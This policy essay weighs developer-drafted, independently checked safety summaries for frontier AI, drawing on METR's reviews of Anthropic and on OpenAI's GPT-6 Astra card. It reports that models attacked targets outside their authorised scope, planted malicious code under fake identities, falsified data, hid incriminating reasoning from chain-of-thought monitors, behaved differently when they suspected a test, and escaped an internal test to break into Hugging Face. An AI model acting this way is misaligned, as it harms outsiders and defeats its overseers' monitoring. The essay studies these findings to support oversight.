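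One dispute was about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that five had at first given a different answer, as the system card acknowledged. Anthropic contacted those five, but one never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 participants who thought the model was below the threshold and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

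An ordinary consistency check could have caught that mistake, but not the bigger problem, which was the survey's design. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the answer of someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have counted as evidence of safety. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might bias people towards reassuring answers. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

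Anthropic had the power to veto or redact these two 2026 reviews. It didn't redact the May review, and METR reworded a minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. The veto could still affect what a reviewer is willing to write, and the public would probably never learn about a review that a company blocked.

For the August risk report, METR reviewed the two sections separately:

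- **Misalignment, 20 October.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions. thezvi summarises the outcome as criticism of the method but agreement that the risk is low.
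- **Automated research, 5 November.** For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

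The second disagreement is more serious than a miscounted survey answer, because crossing a threshold is supposed to change how a company manages its models. METR needed the internal data to reach its view. It published the review 83 days after the risk report, and until then the public had only Anthropic's account.

Even preparing for an outside check can reveal mistakes. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious.

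### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No audits under the accord seem to have been published yet.

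Anthropic acted on its own commitment first. By mid-October it had given METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. This should help with omissions, since an embedded researcher can look for documents that nobody offered. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork, though he would still rather have them there than not.

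METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest published example of what deep access can produce. Anthropic says this project is separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them. METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

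METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company calling for a slower race. METR could say that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR for much of the argument.

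METR has also tried writing the report itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used non-public information from AI companies and drew its own conclusions. This gave it more independence than reviewing someone else's text would. But a company could silently drop out at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a missing company never took part or left because it disliked the draft. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

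### Scores for completeness and reasoning

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure disclosure across companies. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether the company discloses a particular fact about its data, its model or how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies get credit for publishing information, but the researchers don't check it against company records, so an inaccurate system card could score well.

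METR's reviews cover only one company but look at whether its claims hold up. The reviewers grade each major claim on its reasoning and on whether the report presents the evidence clearly and adequately. Counting the grades in three of the reviews gives:

| Report by Anthropic | Claims graded | Significant problems with reasoning | Significant problems with the information provided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
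| Pilot report, 2025 (after revision) | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 (before revision) | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Automated research, February 2026 (assuming the survey correction) | 5 | 3 | 0 |

METR didn't grade every claim for information. The rise in reasoning problems doesn't show that Anthropic became careless, because the first report had already been through several rounds of comments, and more capable models are harder to show to be safe. The two later reports mostly described the evidence adequately. Their main weakness was that Anthropic drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported.

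### Drafters, checkers and penalties

| Document | Drafter | Checker | Timing of the check | Penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card or transparency report, California | Developer | None required | None | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| The same, New York (from 2027) | Developer | None required | None | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
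| The same, Illinois (from 2027) | Developer | Independent auditor, for compliance with the Act | Yearly from 2028, usually after release | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois audit report (from 2028) | Auditor; the developer redacts the public copy | No second checker required | None | None specific to the auditor in the published summaries of the law |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Developer | METR, for some sections and by agreement | Same day as publication for the pilot; weeks or months afterwards for the August 2026 report | Same as for a system card in California |
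| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, which can redact confidential information | Before publication | None specific |
| EU Model Report | Developer | AI Office, which can examine it but needn't approve it | From about the time of release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to a formal request |
| EU summarised version | Developer | None required | None | None specific to the summary |

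## Would a developer-drafted, independently checked summary work for frontier AI?

A developer can draft a useful public summary of a frontier model's safety if an independent checker sees the company's internal records and can publish any disagreement. This check would catch wrong figures and missing results. It would help much less when a test measures the wrong thing, which is a serious worry in AI because so many of the tests are new.

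### Proposals for FDA-style oversight

The main proposals to borrow from the FDA mostly concern who should judge a model's safety and on what evidence. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends that developers have to prove their models are safe, that regulators approve the models at set points, and that independent evaluators have access to the models.

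Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on a minimum amount of testing, and they think it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm, the risks can spread, and many companies may contribute to one system. Most of these problems weaken the case for licensing but not for a summary. A regulator that can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe can still check whether a developer reported its test results correctly. But the difficulty of defining the product also affects a summary, because readers need to know which version it describes.

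*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) discusses how developers could use safety cases in their own decisions and to satisfy regulators. To publish a safety case, someone would have to cut the dangerous and commercially sensitive parts without making the argument look stronger than it is.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) comes closest to proposing such a summary. It calls for third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. Such an auditor could also verify the claims in a public summary. But none of these four works seems to propose a short, fixed-format summary that the developer drafts and an outsider checks against the confidential file.

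### Three ways to check a summary

The device systems suggest three designs. In each of them the developer can write the first draft.

| | A regulator edits and issues the text (SSED) | A third party validates the text (SSCP today) | A checker samples texts after publication (EU proposal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the checker must see | Results, transcripts, test set-ups and the reasons for internal decisions | The internal reports and the results behind every figure | The same as for validation, but only for the texts it selects |
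| What it vouches for | The facts and the conclusions | That the text is complete and agrees with the file | Nothing about a text it hasn't selected |
| What it should catch | Wrong figures, omissions, slanted emphasis and conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Wrong figures and omissions, and slanted emphasis if the rules on balance are strict | The same as validation, but only after people have read the text |
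| What it could miss | Results the developer hid, and harms nobody tested for | Those, and mistakes in the internal reports | Those, and every error in the texts it doesn't select |

Suppose a developer tests whether its model will copy its own files to an outside server, and the model does so in 12 of 400 runs. Staff exclude nine of the 12 because the model appeared to have detected the test, so the internal report and the draft summary both give a rate of 0.75%. A validator would find that the two documents agree. A regulator that had read the transcripts could decide to count the nine runs and publish 3% instead.

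Checking only a sample of summaries makes more sense for devices than for AI. The European Commission estimates that there are more than 7,000 SSCPs, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so checking every summary would be feasible. Sampling also leaves some revisions unchecked. If each revision had a one-in-ten chance of selection, there would be a 59% chance that nobody checked any of the first five.

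Validating a public summary would require the fewest new procedures, at least in the EU, where the AI Office could check it against the Model Report it already receives.

### GPT-6 Astra under the SSED's headings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It published a short account of the main safety points, *Safety overview* (2026), and a much longer one with more than 50 figures, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both draw on a confidential Safeguards Report. OpenAI describes part of the card as a "public summary" of that report, so the developer already summarises its own file, which is one half of the SSCP model.

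Most of the SSED's headings have some counterpart in these documents:

| SSED heading | Material on Astra | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General information | Name, release date and a dated change log | Good |
| Indications and contraindications | A general-purpose model, with limits on advanced cyber work and stricter rules for users under 18 | Partial, because there is no fixed list of uses |
| Device description | A few paragraphs on data and training, without the model's size or the computing power used | Thin; competitors could use more detail |
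| Alternatives | Comparisons with OpenAI's earlier models | Partial, because an SSED covers all approved alternatives |
| Marketing history | Use inside OpenAI before release, and an earlier incident | Good |
| Potential adverse effects | Three catastrophic cyberattack scenarios; OpenAI withholds its biological ones | Needs redaction |
| Non-clinical studies | Tests of hacking, biology and resistance to misuse | Good, with some redaction |
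| Primary clinical studies | Simulated use on real tasks, and outside tests | No agreed measure of success |
| Financial disclosure | Names of outside testers | Partial; readers also need to know who paid them |
| Panel recommendation | Advice from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Poor, because no outside panel voted |
| Benefit-risk conclusion and decision | A decision by OpenAI's leadership that the safeguards were sufficient | No agreed way to weigh benefits against risks |

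The pivotal study is the hardest entry to fill. OpenAI doesn't give any test that status, but the best candidate is a simulation based on 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the replies from the software tools. A monitor then graded each ending from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

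This is a decent trial design, with the same tasks for both models and a defined outcome. But the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Comparing two implants would pose a similar problem if patients with the newer one were less likely to mention their symptoms. As an invented example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions and only 45% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 and 76, and the improvement would almost vanish. The real gap in detection rates is probably smaller, because some destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning. An independent checker should ask for the monitor's actual detection rate for each model.

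### Errors that a check could have caught

OpenAI has corrected the card at least once. On 22 September, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A validator who compared the card with the results file would have missed the error, since the wrong numbers were presumably in both. To catch it, someone would have had to inspect the set-up or rerun the test.

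OpenAI found another fault by reading transcripts. In a biology test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it that only one would, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test environment that contained "single_true". A checker who saw only the scores couldn't have found this fault. OpenAI disclosed it and is retiring the test.

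Readers can also check the developer against accounts that outside testers publish themselves. The card reports that the security company Irregular found Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges, against 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty, with success rising from 14% to 63% on easy challenges but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones. OpenAI's total is accurate, but readers learn much more about what the model can do from the breakdown.

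The safety overview's most important fault is its emphasis. In it, OpenAI calls Astra "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". The overview omits a contrary result, reported in the card, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it seemed to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Even if every sentence in the overview is true, the omission would give readers the wrong impression. Under the SSCP's rules on unfavourable results, a notified body should have asked for at least a sentence about the attacks.

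### AISI's later findings

AISI published a fuller study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), on 28 September, 25 days after the release. It tested whether models would attack outsiders when they got stuck on a hacking exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. In the worst cases, Astra tried to get malicious code into a simulated open-source project, sometimes after creating fake identities to win the developers' trust.

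It did this in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. These figures don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use:

- AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. Most began with a note describing many failed attempts at the challenge.
- Other AI models simulated the internet and the people on it, so nothing real was at risk.
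- AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, which would probably have stopped much of the behaviour.
- Some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

Astra also often suspected its surroundings were fake, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. AISI thinks this may explain part of the difference between the models. But the stated reason wasn't always sound. In one case, Astra decided a 64-character code was fake because it miscounted the characters as 63. It also attacked some targets it had earlier described as probably real.

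These findings would have changed the comparison with Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Sol attacked an off-limits service, planted as a trap, in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI found instead that Astra stayed within its limits less well than Sol. Both results could be right, because OpenAI tested attacks on two planted services inside a test network and AISI tested attacks on outside projects. A fair summary would include both results.

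The summary could also have used the findings to give warnings like those on a device's label. When AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them. In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A company that runs Astra unattended could learn from these results to list what is allowed, rule out everything else, and avoid having a script answer requests for permission.

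The design would have determined how soon readers learned all this. AISI tested Astra before its release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), so a regulator that controlled publication could have waited for the better version of the study. A validator would have had only the early result and would have needed a duty to update the summary later. Under sampling, the September report might have prompted someone to select the text, weeks after customers began using the model. OpenAI did add an entry to the card's change log on 29 September, the day after AISI published, but it is about a different product.

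A later test supports OpenAI's account of a different risk, Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which its safety framework requires the strongest safeguards. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On 1 December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network with no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while Sol never did.

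Here too, the conditions favored the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no security team, that AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result still makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of exaggerating Astra's abilities.

### No approval decision to summarise

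No American or European regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, so a summary would have no official decision to explain. That doesn't rule out a summary, since an SSCP doesn't explain the notified body's decision either. OpenAI could also explain its leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

The checker of an AI summary would, however, have less leverage than a notified body, which can withhold a certificate. If the checker refused to sign, the developer could still release the model. A law could partly fix this by requiring developers to include any unresolved objection in the summary. Without such a law, the checker would need at least a contractual right to publish the objection, with no developer veto like the one Anthropic has held over some of METR's reviews.

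### No agreed endpoints

Astra's biology results show that a model can score above or below a threshold depending on how the developer counts refusals. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and OpenAI treats 80% as the mark of expert performance. Astra scored 63.3%, or 38 correct answers. But it declined to answer many questions fully, and OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts these as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. Its method would give about 86% on this test.

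The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI says it had difficulty setting them for three new tests of advanced biological skill, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In a test of whether models can speed up AI research, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs. OpenAI reports that this is below its threshold for high capability but doesn't give the number in the text.

Even a well-designed test may not stay useful for long. AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, but the models solved it as soon as the institute tried them, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. OpenAI likewise retired several tests in the Astra card because its models had become too capable for them.

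An independent checker can confirm that the developer fixed its threshold before running the test, reported every test it ran, and disclosed how it counted refusals. Readers would then at least know what a score meant. They still couldn't compare one company's model with another's unless both models were given the same tests. A public body such as AISI is better placed to arrange that than a checker who works for one company.

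### Frequent releases and use inside the company

A slow check would soon be out of date. OpenAI added two more models to the Astra card on 22 September and a set of always-on agents on 29 September. TRT Haber reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was on general release about two weeks before AISI's December announcement. If a check of the Astra card had taken 83 days, as METR's slower review of Anthropic's August report did, it would have finished in late November, after GPT-6.2 Astra became available.

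The developer could keep one base summary for a family of models and have the checker read only the changes. Most changes would need little attention if the model and its safeguards stayed the same. But the FDA handles device supplements this way, and the Sprint Fidelis lead shows how different a product can become from the original under such a system. The checker, not the developer, should therefore decide when a model has changed enough to need a new summary.

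Some of the danger also comes before release, too early for a summary published at launch to warn anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described its controls on internal use in the Astra card, but only once the model was on sale.

To cover internal use, a developer could give the checker a confidential draft before employees start using the model widely, then publish it at launch or by a fixed date. This early check might matter more than the public one, because the developer could still fix any problems the checker found.

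### Details that could help attackers

Device companies mostly ask for secrecy to protect themselves from competitors, but some of the secrecy in the Astra card protects the public. OpenAI withholds the names of products in which Astra found unknown security flaws, and the methods it used to exploit them. OpenAI also omits its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, though it shared them with selected outsiders.

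A summary can work around many of these gaps. Readers can learn that Astra broke out of a hardened browser after 29 hours, and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, without knowing which browser it was. The checker could confirm privately that the product is as well defended as the company claims. Many of these secrets are also temporary. OpenAI could name a product once its maintainers have fixed the flaw, and the summary could give a date for the checker to review each redaction. The biological scenarios, though, may have to stay confidential indefinitely.

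The bigger risk is that a developer removes embarrassing information by claiming it would be dangerous to publish. METR has shown with Anthropic's reports that an outsider can read the redacted passages and judge whether the company had good reasons to remove them.

### Too few checkers, and who pays them

Testing a model like Astra is difficult even for specialists. During a routine evaluation in the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a well-resourced government institute can lose control of a test, a new auditing firm could too. Testers also have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, and AISI didn't finish some of its planned tests.

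Checking a document is much safer than running the model, and more people could do it. Someone who understands statistics and can read test records could find a wrong figure or a missing study. But they would probably have missed the HealthBench misconfiguration, and might not have questioned a monitor that relied on the chain of thought. The shortage of checkers is therefore worst for the most valuable checks.

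Governments have some of the necessary experts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new flaws in an OpenAI product and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. But CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so they depend on the company's cooperation.

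Having developers choose and pay their own checkers could be a bigger problem for AI than it is for devices. A notified body can have many clients and survive the loss of one. If six companies made up the market for AI checks, a checker that annoyed one of them could lose a sixth of its potential customers. A public authority could instead collect the fees and assign the checkers. Developers should be able to afford the fees, since even at a thousand times the median fee for validating an SSCP, a check would cost less than 1% of the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" under California law.

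### Too much trust in the stamp

A patient who sees that a notified body validated an implant's SSCP may take that as an endorsement of the implant. Readers could make the same mistake about an AI model, and would be less likely to discover it because few people can judge a model's safety for themselves.

Apollo's results show how an accurate, officially validated figure could still mislead. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. A validator could confirm those numbers, and a developer could then advertise a two-hundredfold improvement. But in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it knew it was being tested. Apollo therefore warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

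OpenAI printed that warning in the card, along with AISI's statement that it made no claim about how well monitors could oversee Astra overall. A checker's stamp should be as specific. The checker could use the stamp, at the top of the summary, to state which records it read and on what date, whether it ran any tests itself, and which of the developer's conclusions it disputes. Before adopting any wording, a regulator could show the summary with the stamp to one group of readers and without it to another, and ask both how safe they think the model is. If the stamp makes readers more confident that the model is safe, and not just that the summary is accurate, the wording needs to change.
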